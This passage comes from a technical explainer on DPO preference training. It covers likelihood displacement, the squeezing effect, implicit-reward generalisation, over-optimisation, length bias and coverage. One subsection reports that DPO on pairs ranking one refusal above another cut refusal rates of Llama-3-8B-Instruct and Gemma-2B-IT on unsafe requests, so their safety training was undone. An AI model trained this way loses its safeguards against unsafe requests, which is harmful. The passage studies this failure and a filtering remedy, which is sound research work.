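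Made-up vectors with two entries illustrate the effect. The first entry stands for how strongly a word negates and the second for how common it is, with "No" at (1, 1), "Never" at (2, 0) and "Yes" at (−1, 1). The difference between "No" and "Never" is (−1, 1), which points away from negation. A step of size one in this direction leaves the score of "No" unchanged, lowers that of "Never" by 2 and raises that of "Yes" by 2. If the three words started at 85%, 5% and 10%, they end at about 53%, 0.4% and 46%. "No" is now much more likely relative to "Never", as the label required, but the model outputs "Yes" almost half the time.

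For longer responses, hidden embeddings matter too. Razin and colleagues derived a measure called the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

$$\mathrm{CHES} = H_w \cdot H_l - \|H_w\|^2$$

Here $H_w$ is the sum of the hidden embeddings over all positions in the chosen response, and $H_l$ is the same sum for the rejected one. The score has the same form as the condition in the one-step calculation for the chosen response's probability to fall, but it uses hidden embeddings instead of full gradients. Computing it takes only one pass through the data.

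The team ranked the pairs in two general preference datasets by this score, took groups of 512 from five points in the ranking, and trained on each group separately. On UltraFeedback, the probability of the chosen responses fell more in groups with higher scores and rose in the lowest-scoring groups. Counting the edits needed to turn one response into the other didn't predict displacement, and neither did comparing only the final hidden embeddings.

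### A model that learned to refuse less

Displacement can also undo safety training. Razin and colleagues tried to train two models that already refused most unsafe requests to refuse more of them. Each model wrote two responses to every prompt in SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe requests. A judge model labelled the refusals, which were always preferred to non-refusals, and a reward model chose the preferred response when both or neither were refusals. After DPO, the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%. The drops on held-out prompts were similar. A trade-off between safety and helpfulness can't explain the result, because the models weren't trained on any data that encouraged helpfulness.

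In over 70% of the pairs, both responses were refusals. Like "No" over "Never", these pairs rank one refusal above another, and training on them can weaken refusal in general. Training only on pairs in which neither response was a refusal did similar damage.

Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised refusal rates instead of lowering them. The adjustment matters because long rejected responses tend to have high CHES scores. Adding an SFT term to the loss also raised refusal rates, but by less than filtering did. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well as keeping 5%, but refusal rates fell again when more were kept. A team with a few hundred pairs may not be able to discard so many, and could instead collect pairs that contrast a refusal with a non-refusal.

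*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) argues against discarding difficult pairs. Its method, MixDPO, uses them for SFT instead, which trains only on the chosen response. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and general preference data, MixDPO did better than DPO with an added SFT term. The two findings are compatible because both methods stop difficult pairs from lowering the probability of a rejected response.

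### The squeezing effect

Lowering the probability of a response that is already unlikely can concentrate probability on the model's most likely output. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, call this the squeezing effect. It comes from the softmax, the function that turns token scores into probabilities. When a gradient step lowers one token's log-probability, it raises the other tokens' scores, each in proportion to its current probability, so the most likely of them gains the most.

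Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 70%, 20%, 9% and 1%, and training pushes down the last. After a step of size one on the scores, they have about 80.3%, 13.9%, 5.6% and 0.2%. The leading token gained 10.3 percentage points, but only 0.8 of them came from the rejected token, and the rest came from the two tokens that training had not rejected. If training had instead rejected the 20% token, 14.4 of the leader's 17.7 points would have come from it. The side effect is therefore worse when the model would rarely write the rejected text, as is common when the pairs come from people or other models.

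Ren and Sutherland tested this on models of up to 2.8 billion parameters by tracking many kinds of response during DPO, including the chosen and rejected ones, rephrasings of both, and unrelated text. None became more likely. But the greedy tokens, which are the most probable tokens at each position of the chosen response, did. Their total log-probability rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes, faster than that of the chosen responses had risen during SFT. A model that puts more and more probability on the tokens that are already most probable is more likely to repeat phrases, which may explain some of the degenerate text that people see after long DPO runs.

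Their remedy is to run SFT on both the chosen and rejected responses before DPO, so that DPO no longer has to lower the probability of text that is already very unlikely. Before DPO, the model was slightly worse than the standard one, winning 47% of comparisons with it. After four passes of DPO, it won 69% with ChatGPT as the judge and 60% with Claude. The method is risky where the rejected responses are harmful, because it teaches the model to produce them and relies on DPO to undo that.

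*3D-Properties* (Yan, Miao and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar process, in which the rejected response's probability drops drastically, training degrades into merely suppressing that response, and probability disperses to unseen responses. The paper argues from the gradient of the loss with respect to the two probabilities, which is larger for the rejected response than for the chosen one by a factor of $\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)/\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)$. If the chosen response has a probability of 0.4 and the rejected one 0.001, that factor is 400, and it grows without limit as the rejected response's probability approaches zero.

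This overstates the imbalance, because training changes probabilities only through the model's parameters. A parameter change that moves a log-probability by a fixed amount moves a small probability very little, which cancels the large factor. The DPO gradient gives the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses the same weight. Equal weights can still have unequal effects, because the softmax makes a token's log-probability respond weakly to changes in the scores when the token is nearly certain and strongly when it is unlikely.

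In a simulation by Yan and colleagues with four prompts and ten responses, the chosen responses first became more likely, then declined over hundreds of training passes, while two responses missing from the data gained probability. The decline was mildest when the model initially gave both chosen and rejected responses a fairly high probability.

They found a similar pattern when training Baichuan2-13B on mathematics problems. Before DPO, GPT-4 gave full marks to 32.2% of the model's solutions. This rose to 37.1% after DPO on pairs of the model's own solutions and fell to 26.8% when both solutions came from elsewhere. With a 33-billion-parameter model, the two kinds of pairs gave almost the same result, 47.5% and 46.6% respectively. The solutions also differed in quality and style, so the squeezing effect alone can't explain the results.

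### When a fall is harmless

A lower probability for the chosen response is not in itself a loss of quality. There are many good ways to summarise the beach post, and if training moves probability from summary B to better summaries that nobody happened to write down, the policy has improved. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov and colleagues go further and argue that some decline is to be expected. They start from an identity:

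$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = -\beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi\big)$$

The right-hand side is negative whenever the policy differs from the reference model, so the average implicit reward over the reference model's own responses must fall. In the three-summary example from the derivation, the best policy's average log-ratio is −0.25, even though the best summary's probability rose from 50% to 78%. Developers often run SFT on the chosen responses first, which makes those responses typical of the reference model, so their average implicit reward should fall too. In the team's Reddit experiment, the chosen responses' implicit rewards fell when DPO followed such an SFT stage and stayed above zero when it didn't.

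The identity explains the direction of the change but not its size. It also assumes the chosen responses are a fair sample from the reference model, which is only approximately true after SFT. Rafailov and colleagues warn that lowering the probability of all the data in favour of "extrapolated responses" could cause overfitting.

Experiments support a moderate version of the reply. In *AIPO* (2024), a variant of DPO kept improving while the log-probabilities of both chosen and rejected responses fell. In *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Shi, Land and colleagues trained models with 7 and 35 billion parameters using DPO, IPO and a third loss, and compared their answers with those of other models. The best policies usually had middling values for both the probability of the chosen responses and the gap between chosen and rejected responses,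 and the highest value of either did not give the best results. A slight fall in the probability of the chosen responses was associated with more varied output and better answers to new prompts, while a higher probability was associated with better recall of facts.

The fall in the chosen responses' probability helped only up to a point. In the DPO and IPO runs, the model's next-token choices first became more varied, then narrowed again, and quality often began to decline at about the time they narrowed. By then the policy was giving more probability to tokens that people wouldn't choose. So for a general chatbot, a small fall is no reason to stop training. A fall matters more when the chosen response is the only acceptable answer, as when a model must reproduce a fixed format.

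### Changing the loss

Several methods add a term to the DPO loss that depends on more than the difference between the two log-ratios. DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, penalises the policy only when the chosen response becomes less likely than under the reference model. Shi and colleagues describe the penalty as a term inside the sigmoid, subtracted from the log-ratio gap. In the example at the start of this section, the gap was 5 and the chosen response's log-probability had fallen by 5. With a penalty weight of 1, the two cancel, so the loss returns to 0.693 and the change doesn't reduce it. If the rejected response's log-probability had fallen by 20, the gap would still be 10 after the penalty, so the term discourages displacement but doesn't rule it out.

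A more common choice is to add the SFT loss on the chosen response:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w)}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)\big]$$

The SFT term's upward push on the chosen response doesn't weaken as the margin grows, whereas DPO's does. With β = 0.1, DPO multiplies the chosen response's gradient by about 0.038 at a margin of 0.5 and by less than 0.001 at a margin of 5. An SFT term with λ = 0.1 multiplies it by 0.1 at both margins. *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (2024) found that adding the term stopped the chosen solutions' probability from falling on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and improved the results. When SFT was run before DPO instead, the probability fell more steeply. According to Shi and colleagues, the developers of Llama 3.1 and Nemotron also used such a term.

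The SFT term pulls the policy towards the dataset's responses even when better ones exist. In experiments by Shi and colleagues, the term had little effect on quality when it didn't change the probability of the chosen responses, and raising that probability too far could make the policy worse. Yan and colleagues tried a gentler option, using a smaller β for rejected responses than for chosen ones. This helped a model write poems in a strict form, but the gains became unreliable when the β for rejected responses fell below about 0.08, with the β for chosen responses at 0.1.

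Pipano and colleagues instead derived the loss from a different divergence, so that the restricted penalty is lowest when a response keeps its reference probability. The resulting loss, SquaredPO, divides the β for each response by $t$, so β grows as the response becomes less likely. If the chosen response's probability doesn't change and the rejected one's log-probability falls by 3, the margin at β = 0.1 is 6.0, compared with 0.3 under DPO. The pair's weight is then close to zero, long before the rejected response's probability has collapsed.

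Researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on Reddit summaries with DPO and with a new loss, SquaredPO, and compared the results with the starting model. DPO's win rate was 51.8% after one pass through the data, 45.0% after two and 34.7% after four, while SquaredPO's stayed close to 51%. Of the chosen responses that became less likely in the first pass, 99.63% kept falling in each of the next three under DPO, compared with 4.21% under SquaredPO. But SquaredPO barely improved on the starting model, so the experiment is better evidence that it prevents damage than that it teaches the preferences well. The researchers also used standard DPO settings, which they hadn't tuned for SquaredPO.

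The most direct way to counter squeezing would be to penalise the response that gains probability from it. *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (Sun, 2026) does something close to this. Before training, the reference model generates a greedy response to every prompt by picking the most probable token at each step. If the policy gives the rejected response a higher probability than the chosen one, the loss also penalises the policy for making the greedy response likely. The penalty grows with the size of that misranking. Sun abbreviates the method to DPOP, which is also the usual abbreviation for DPO-Positive, a different method that aims to keep the chosen response likely.

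On AlpacaEval 2.0, which tests how well models follow general instructions and corrects for response length, Sun's method raised the win rate of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 41.8% with DPO to 46.4%. For a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, the win rate rose from 66.9% to 78.2%. Sun tuned the settings on the same benchmark, which may have inflated these results, and didn't measure whether the chosen responses kept their probability.

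The rule for applying the penalty compares raw probabilities, and a long response is usually less probable than a short one, so a good long answer can trigger the penalty even when the policy has learned the preference. The reference model's greedy response may also be good, and Sun leaves open how to tell when it should be penalised.

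## How overfitting shows during training, and how it is limited

People use "overfitting" to mean three things in a DPO run: the policy ranks nearly every training pair correctly, its loss on held-out pairs rises, or its responses to new prompts get worse. Only the last matters to the model's users, but measuring it requires generating text, so developers often track the other two instead, although both can be misleading.

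### Accuracy, loss and response quality

A policy ranks a pair correctly if it gives the chosen response a higher implicit reward than the rejected one. Accuracy depends only on whether this difference, the margin, is positive, while the loss also depends on its size. Suppose a held-out set has four pairs, three with a margin of 1 and one with a margin of −1. The accuracy is 75% and the average loss is 0.56. If further training multiplies every margin by five, the accuracy is still 75%, but the average loss rises to 1.26, above the 0.69 of an untrained policy. The policy has become overconfident about the pair it ranks wrongly, but this doesn't necessarily mean its responses have got worse.

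High accuracy doesn't guarantee good responses either. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained a 1-billion-parameter model on pairs of routes through a network of points. The chosen route in each pair visited every point once and returned to the start, and the rejected route didn't. The implicit reward ranked every training pair and 99.3% of the test pairs correctly, but the model couldn't generate a single valid route.

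They also prove that, in general, a policy can rank every correct response above every incorrect one by a margin of δ while raising the total probability of correct responses by a factor of at most exp(δ/β). With a margin of 0.2 and β = 0.1, that factor is 7.4. If the reference model finds a valid route once in a billion attempts, the trained policy may still need more than 100 million attempts.

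A model can also keep improving after it appears to overfit. Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023), in *Zephyr*, saw near-perfect accuracy on the training pairs after one epoch (one full pass through the data). They took this as a sign of strong overfitting, but the model's scores on chat benchmarks kept rising for two more epochs.

Developers also can't compare loss values between runs that use different values of β. For the same policy, a log-ratio gap of 10 gives a loss of 0.31 at β = 0.1 and 0.64 at β = 0.01. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (Kruzhilov, 2026) shows runs with nearly identical loss curves whose KL divergences from the reference model differ several-fold.

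### Quality rises and then falls

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, measured how response quality changes as a policy moves away from its reference model. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters for one epoch on about 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries, using DPO, IPO and SLiC with seven values of β for each loss. The SLiC loss falls linearly until the margin reaches 1 and is zero after that. They used GPT-4 to compare the policies' summaries of 256 held-out posts with summaries from the dataset.

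With all three losses, the win rate first rose as the KL divergence grew, then fell. Runs with a loose constraint often did best after a quarter of the epoch (about 180 updates), then got worse as the KL divergence kept growing. The team saved only a few checkpoints per run, so the true peaks may have come somewhat earlier or later.

By that point the policy had been trained on each pair at most once, so it can't have got worse by memorising repeated examples. The pattern looks more like the over-optimisation seen in RLHF. DPO has no separate reward model, but its implicit reward can be just as inaccurate for responses outside the dataset. The team attributes this to the loss, which leaves the probabilities of those responses largely unconstrained, as described in the previous section.

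At the same β, the 1-billion-parameter model moved much further from its reference model than the larger ones did, and its quality began to fall almost at once. IPO was less prone to over-optimisation than DPO or SLiC, and at 6.9 billion parameters it showed little or none. This fits the theory behind IPO's finite target, but the IPO runs also ended at lower KL divergences, so some may not have moved far enough from the reference model for quality to fall. The team saw similar curves for DPO and SLiC with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model trained on dialogue. They didn't test models larger than 6.9 billion parameters.

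They fitted the results with a formula that Gao, Schulman and Hilton had found for RLHF with a separate reward model:

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

Here $R$ is zero when the policy hasn't moved, so it is easiest to read as the gain over the starting model. The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the size of the model and the dataset, and $b$ is unrelated to DPO's β. The slope of the curve is $a - b - b\log d$, which is steep at first and flattens as $d$ grows. It reaches zero at

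$$d^* = e^{\,a/b - 1}$$

where the gain is $b\,d^*$. Beyond that point, moving further from the reference model lowers quality. With made-up constants of $a$ = 0.06 and $b$ = 0.02, the gain in win rate is 12 percentage points at a KL divergence of 10, peaks at 15 points near 55, and is back down to 10 points at 200. It disappears at about 403. In this formula the whole gain is always gone once the KL divergence is $e^2$, or about 7.4, times its value at the peak.

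The formula's error was half that of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well as the formula. The experiments therefore support a rise and fall, but do not favour this formula over the quadratic in $d$. Developers also cannot use the formula to predict the peak of a new run, because they must first train and evaluate several policies to estimate $a$ and $b$.

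### How poorly the implicit reward generalises

In the same experiments, neither the accuracy of the implicit reward nor the loss predicted win rates. For DPO and SLiC, Rafailov and colleagues found little or no correlation between accuracy and win rate. IPO showed a weak correlation, but only because larger models both ranked pairs better and wrote better summaries. Among IPO models of the same size, it disappeared.

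One reason is that an implicit reward can rank familiar text well but unfamiliar text badly. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) compared DPO's implicit reward with explicit reward models trained on the same pairs, using three language models with 2 or 7 billion parameters. The explicit reward model was more accurate in only 52% of comparisons on held-out pairs from the training dataset, but in over 90% on pairs from other datasets. On those other datasets, the implicit reward's accuracy was 3% lower on average and 7% lower at worst.

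Even a gap of 3% can affect later training. After two further rounds of DPO on new responses, the win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval reached 13.9% when the explicit reward model labelled the responses and 11.1% when the implicit reward did.

Razin and colleagues attribute the gap to the implicit reward's dependence on exact wording. In one experiment, the prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement, and the team wrote four chosen responses that agreed and four rejected ones that disagreed. Both explicit and implicit rewards ranked these responses perfectly. When the team paraphrased the responses, the explicit reward models still ranked 100% correctly, but the implicit rewards ranked only about 2% correctly. Guessing would give 50%, so training on one set of wordings had made the policy favour the wrong answer when the responses were reworded.

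An explicit reward model computes its score from the hidden embedding of the finished response. Paraphrases tend to have similar embeddings, so what the model learns from one wording carries over to others. An implicit reward is a sum over token probabilities, and words that fit the same place in a sentence compete for probability. Making one phrase for agreement more likely can therefore make its synonyms less likely. Similarly, training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" could raise the probability of "Yes".

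The same weakness appeared with real preference data. The team trained both kinds of reward on UltraFeedback, using six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and had GPT-4.1 paraphrase the test responses or translate them into French or Spanish. The explicit reward models usually ranked these versions more accurately than the implicit rewards did. On mathematics and programming, which were new subjects, the implicit rewards did as well or better. However, Lin and colleagues found the explicit reward model better even when only the prompts changed, from Reddit posts to news articles. The evidence that implicit rewards generalise worse is therefore stronger for unfamiliar wording than for unfamiliar subjects.

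Accuracy on held-out pairs has limited value because those pairs usually come from the same dataset as the training pairs, and an implicit reward is most accurate on text from that dataset. As training continues, the policy's own responses drift away from that text.

### Longer responses

Over-optimisation is easiest to see in the length of responses. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, used DPO to train 2.8-billion-parameter models on Reddit summaries and on dialogues. The chosen responses were only slightly longer than the rejected ones, averaging 37.9 tokens against 35.2 for summaries and 79.6 against 75.7 for dialogues. Yet the trained models' responses were about twice as long as those in the data, and a smaller β made them even longer.

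The implicit reward showed little preference for length on the dataset's responses, but length accounted for 30–46% of its variation on the policy's responses. A check on held-out pairs from the dataset would therefore have missed this bias.

To counter it, Park and colleagues subtracted a penalty for each token from the reward in the original objective and repeated the derivation of DPO. With $m$ for the margin and $|y|$ for the number of tokens, the loss becomes

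$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(m + \alpha\,(|y_w| - |y_l|)\big)\Big]$$

If the chosen response is 50 tokens longer and α is 0.01, the length term adds 0.5 inside the sigmoid. Length then accounts for part of the preference, so the policy learns less from that pair. If the chosen response is shorter, the term is negative and the pair gets more weight.

On the dialogue data, standard DPO reached its best win rate within the first 10% of an epoch, when its answers were already almost twice as long as the SFT model's. Over the rest of the two epochs, length and KL divergence kept growing but the win rate didn't. With the length penalty, the win rate rose steadily throughout training. The final policy trained with the penalty beat the standard one, with answers about half as long and less than 40% of the KL divergence.

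The judge was GPT-4, which tends to favour long answers. Park and colleagues therefore think that standard DPO's early gains came from longer answers, and that it then failed to learn subtler features of the preferences. An early peak in win rate may partly reflect the judge's bias.

Length doesn't explain all over-optimisation, though. When Rafailov and colleagues added the same penalty in their summarisation experiments, quality still rose and then fell, and the penalty may have made the fall worse. Another variant, from *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), reduces the influence of length on the likelihoods themselves, and shortened responses by 10–40% while improving performance.

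### Repeated epochs and more data

Zephyr is the best-known example of a model that improved with repeated epochs of DPO. Tunstall and colleagues started with Mistral 7B, ran SFT on about 200,000 dialogues, and then ran DPO on preference pairs built from 64,000 prompts. After one epoch of DPO, the model scored 7.00 on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers out of 10, and won 86.1% of its AlpacaEval comparisons. The final model, after three epochs, scored 7.34 and won 90.6%. But longer DPO training made the model worse if SFT had run for more than one epoch.

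These gains don't establish that three epochs is a safe choice. GPT-4 both rated the training responses and judged the results, and the team acknowledges that it may favour long answers and models trained on its own judgements. In the previous section's Reddit experiments, by contrast, DPO's win rate fell with repeated epochs. The models, data and judging differed between the two studies, so other teams can't carry over an epoch count from either.

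The newer studies of repeated data mostly concern supervised training, and they disagree:

- *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found overfitting after two epochs of SFT on 5,000 examples. With 10,000 or 15,000 examples, longer training still didn't pay, because models got worse at following explicit instructions with each epoch. Each of those checks used only 50 prompts.
- *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) compared equal training times on paraphrase detection, a classification task. Two epochs on 283,000 examples gave an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 86.2. Ten epochs on a tenth of the data gave 82.3.
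- *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on long chains of reasoning. After 16 epochs it had memorised its examples almost perfectly, whether there were 200 or 3,200 of them. Its accuracy on reasoning benchmarks still rose with every increase in epochs, and the loss on held-out examples was a poor guide to this.

The last result shows that memorisation need not harm a model, but it may not carry over to DPO, because repeating a preference pair keeps lowering the probability of a bad response, while repeating an SFT example only pushes the policy towards a good one.

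A DPO experiment on dataset size suggests that extra pairs can also do harm if they train only half of the intended behaviour. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model for one epoch on between 20% and 100% of a preference dataset. Additional data generally helped less as the dataset grew. When the pairs trained only resistance to misleading arguments, resistance soon stopped improving, but the model continued to become less likely to accept valid corrections, which a test of resistance alone would have missed.

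### Warning signs in the token probabilities

In their study of likelihood over-optimisation, Shi and colleagues propose two warning signs that developers can compute from the policy's next-token probabilities, without a judge. Both use the ten most probable tokens at each position.

One sign of overfitting is that the entropy of those ten tokens rises at first and then falls. Entropy measures how evenly the probability is spread. For example, three tokens with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% have an entropy of 1.49 bits, which falls to 0.88 bits if the probabilities change to 80%, 15% and 5%. In the DPO and IPO runs, the fall reflects the narrowing of next-token choices described in the previous section, which often came with a decline in quality.

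The other sign is a fall in the total probability of the ten tokens, meaning the policy increasingly picks unlikely words. This happened in runs with a hinge loss similar to SLiC. Entropy kept rising, so a developer watching only for a fall in entropy would have missed the decline. Such a flat distribution can make a model switch languages mid-response.

Shi and colleagues suggest stopping training when entropy drops below a threshold, but they don't give a general value for that threshold. They show that the turning points coincide, but they don't show that a stopping rule based on them produces better models. The right entropy also depends on the task, since a request for a random number should produce a broad distribution and a fixed format should produce a narrow one. The signs are therefore most useful for deciding when to run a proper evaluation.

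### Choosing a checkpoint and settings

The best-supported way to limit overfitting is to generate responses to held-out prompts from several checkpoints, have people or a judge model compare them, and keep the checkpoint that does best. The experiments above show why accuracy and loss can't replace this comparison. Since quality can peak within the first epoch, evaluating only at the end of each epoch can miss the best checkpoint. Developers also need to track response length, because a judge biased towards long answers can hide a decline in quality.

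Small evaluations are noisy. With 256 prompts and a win rate near 50%, the 95% margin of error is about six percentage points in each direction, so a difference of two or three points between checkpoints is weak evidence that one is better. A team that picks the best of many checkpoints needs a separate set of prompts for the final test.

β has experimental support as well, within limits. In the experiments by Rafailov and colleagues and by Park and colleagues, larger values kept the policy closer to the reference model. But β also multiplies the gradient, so lowering it shrinks the updates. Kruzhilov assumes that training on a pair effectively stops when its gradient with respect to the log-ratio gap drops below a tolerance τ. The gap at that point is

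$$h = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(\frac{\beta}{\tau} - 1\right)$$

With τ = 0.0006, close to the value that fits the experiments, the gap is 51 at β = 0.1, 275 at β = 0.01 and 424 at β = 0.002. Below β = 0.0012, the updates are too small for training to start. In tests on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with plain gradient descent, the KL divergence per token was 0.83 at β = 0.002 and 0.54 at β = 0.01, while the policy hardly moved at the smallest values of β. Most developers use Adam-type optimisers, which rescale the updates and hide much of this effect unless β is very small. At ordinary values, raising β still holds the policy back, but a team that changes β may also need to retune the learning rate.

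Published DPO settings vary, even though β = 0.1 is common. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) uses two epochs and a low learning rate, which is typical of recent practice.

| Work | Peak learning rate | β | DPO epochs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tunstall and colleagues | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.1 | 3 in the final model |
| Rafailov and colleagues | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | seven values | 1 |
| *What Matters in Data for DPO?* | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.1 | 2 |
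| Lin and colleagues | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.03 | 2 |
| Shi and colleagues | 5 × 10⁻⁶ or 1 × 10⁻⁵ | six values | at most 1 |

With a low learning rate, the policy changes more slowly, which gives developers more checkpoints to choose from before quality falls. The support for using a low rate to protect against over-optimisation comes mostly from common practice. The evidence on how many epochs to use is mixed, so one epoch with several evaluations is a reasonable start. A team can continue training if the generated responses are still improving.

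Low-rank adapters have the weakest evidence for limiting overfitting. They freeze the model's original weights and train small added matrices, which saves memory and leaves far fewer parameters to fit. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, models with adapters lost about as much instruction-following ability per epoch as models trained without them, although fitting fewer parameters might be expected to reduce overfitting. That experiment used SFT, so it doesn't settle the question for DPO. The Pythia results are another reason not to assume that fewer parameters help, since the smallest models over-optimised soonest and relied most on simple features such as length.

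## Dataset coverage and the use of fresh responses

A preference dataset provides direct evidence only about the responses it contains. Coverage is how well those responses represent the ones the trained policy may generate. Poor coverage affects DPO and PPO differently because PPO trains on responses the policy has just generated.

### A small example of coverage

Suppose the reference model can write three summaries of the beach post, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.499 and 0.001, and developers sample 100 preference pairs from it. The chance that the third summary never appears among the 200 sampled summaries is $0.999^{200}$, or about 82%. If it never appears, the labels contain no direct evidence about its quality.

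When the dataset's responses come from the reference model, theorists measure coverage with the largest ratio between the two models' probabilities:

$$C = \max_{x,\,y}\; \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

A policy that always writes the third summary has a ratio of 1,000. This ratio limits how much errors can grow when the policy moves away from the data. If the implicit reward is exact for the first two summaries and wrong by 3 for the third, its average squared error is 0.009 over the reference model's responses and 9 over this policy's responses, which is 1,000 times as large.

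### Why online methods need less coverage

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, distinguish global coverage, which limits the ratio for every possible policy, from local coverage, which limits it only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model. They prove that if the implicit reward has an average squared error of ε on the data, DPO falls short of the best value of the RLHF objective by at most order $C_{\text{global}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. For reward-based training such as PPO, the same bound holds with $C_{\text{global}}$ replaced by its local counterpart, which is never larger and can be much smaller.

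Local coverage is enough for PPO because its optimal policy can't move arbitrarily far from the reference model. Suppose the reward model's scores lie between −1 and 1. The optimal policy must do at least as well on the objective as the reference model, whose KL penalty is zero. Its average reward can be at most 2 higher, so its penalty can't exceed 2, and at β = 0.1 its KL divergence can't exceed 20. Developers can keep the scores within a fixed range by clipping them. DPO's implicit reward has no such limit because it is a log-ratio, which can take any value.

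In an example with three possible responses, the reference model gives the first two a probability of one half each and the third a probability of zero. The first two have equal rewards, so the best policy is the reference model. If DPO's implicit rewards for both are too low by 0.01, then at β = 0.1 each has a probability of about 0.452, and the third gets the remaining 9.5%. The margin between the first two is still correct, so the DPO loss is as low as it can be, but the KL divergence is infinite. Unlike the earlier example by Xu and colleagues, which relied on a one-sided label, this one works with realistic labels and an almost perfect implicit reward.

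The failure is less severe if the reference model gives the third response a tiny probability, as a real language model would. If that probability were one in a billion, the KL divergence would be about 1.7 and the penalty only 0.17. The harm would then depend mainly on how bad the third response is. The theorem shows that DPO lacks a guarantee, but it doesn't show how often DPO fails.

Sampling from the policy lets the KL penalty correct this kind of drift. A batch of 64 fresh responses would contain about six copies of the third response. Each copy has a log-ratio of about 18.4, so the penalty lowers its reward by 1.84. Training then makes that response less likely. The DPO loss never includes that log-ratio, because the response isn't in the dataset.

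Song and colleagues used this idea in hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO). It computes the DPO loss on the dataset's pairs, has the policy write new responses, and applies a KL penalty to those. The new responses need no labels, so HyPO needs no reward model or critic, but unlike DPO it has to generate responses during training. On Reddit summaries with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, they measured a win rate of 50.5% for HyPO and 44.4% for DPO, with GPT-4 as the judge. The KL divergence was 49 for HyPO and 69 for DPO. PPO had a higher win rate than HyPO in a similar set-up.

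A dataset can't cover every possible response from a language model, but DPO can still work if responses share features. In another example from the same paper, three responses are evenly spaced along a scale, and each starts with a probability of one third. Suppose the dataset contains only the first two, and labellers prefer the second. Training moves the policy along the scale, and after one such step the probabilities might be 9%, 24% and 67%. Both responses in the dataset have become less likely, and most of the probability has moved to the third. This is the right outcome if quality really does rise along the scale. Otherwise, the policy has generalised in the wrong direction, and the dataset can't correct it.

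### A stronger penalty: chi-squared preference optimisation

Fresh samples don't help if the KL penalty itself is too weak. Raising a rare response's probability a thousandfold adds only 6.9β to its penalty, because the penalty depends on the logarithm of the ratio. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, therefore add the chi-squared divergence, which grows much faster. With $z$ for the policy's probability of a response divided by the reference model's, it is

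$$D_{\chi^2}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[(z-1)^2\big]$$

Repeating DPO's derivation with both penalties changes one part of the loss, the link function that turns $z$ into an implicit reward. DPO uses $\log z$. The new method, χPO, uses

$$\phi(z) = z + \log z$$

and its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\chi\text{PO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,\phi(z_w) - \beta\,\phi(z_l)\big)\Big]$$

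with the margin clipped to a fixed range. The logarithm comes from the KL penalty, which the derivation still needs. With the chi-squared penalty alone, the best policy can give some responses a probability of exactly zero, and the formula that recovers the reward from the policy then breaks down.

The new link function greatly reduces how far the best policy can raise a response's probability. If rewards span a range of $R$, the ratio $z$ can reach about $\exp(R/\beta)$ under the KL penalty, but only about $1 + R/\beta$ under the mixed penalty, ignoring constant factors. With a range of 1 and β = 0.1, these limits are about 22,000 and 11. χPO also multiplies the gradient of each response's log-probability by $1 + z$. If the chosen response has become twice as likely and the rejected one half as likely, the factors are 3 and 1.5, so raising the chosen response's log-probability gets twice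 the weight of lowering the rejected one's.

Huang and colleagues illustrate the benefit with an example that has four possible responses. In a version with ten preference pairs, a safe response has a reference probability of 0.5 and a reward of 0.5. Two rare responses have probabilities of 0.05 each, one with a reward of 1 and the other with a reward of 0. A common bad response has the remaining probability of 0.4 and a reward of 0. There is a 12% chance that neither rare response appears in the data, in which case a learner given all other information still has to guess which of the two is good.

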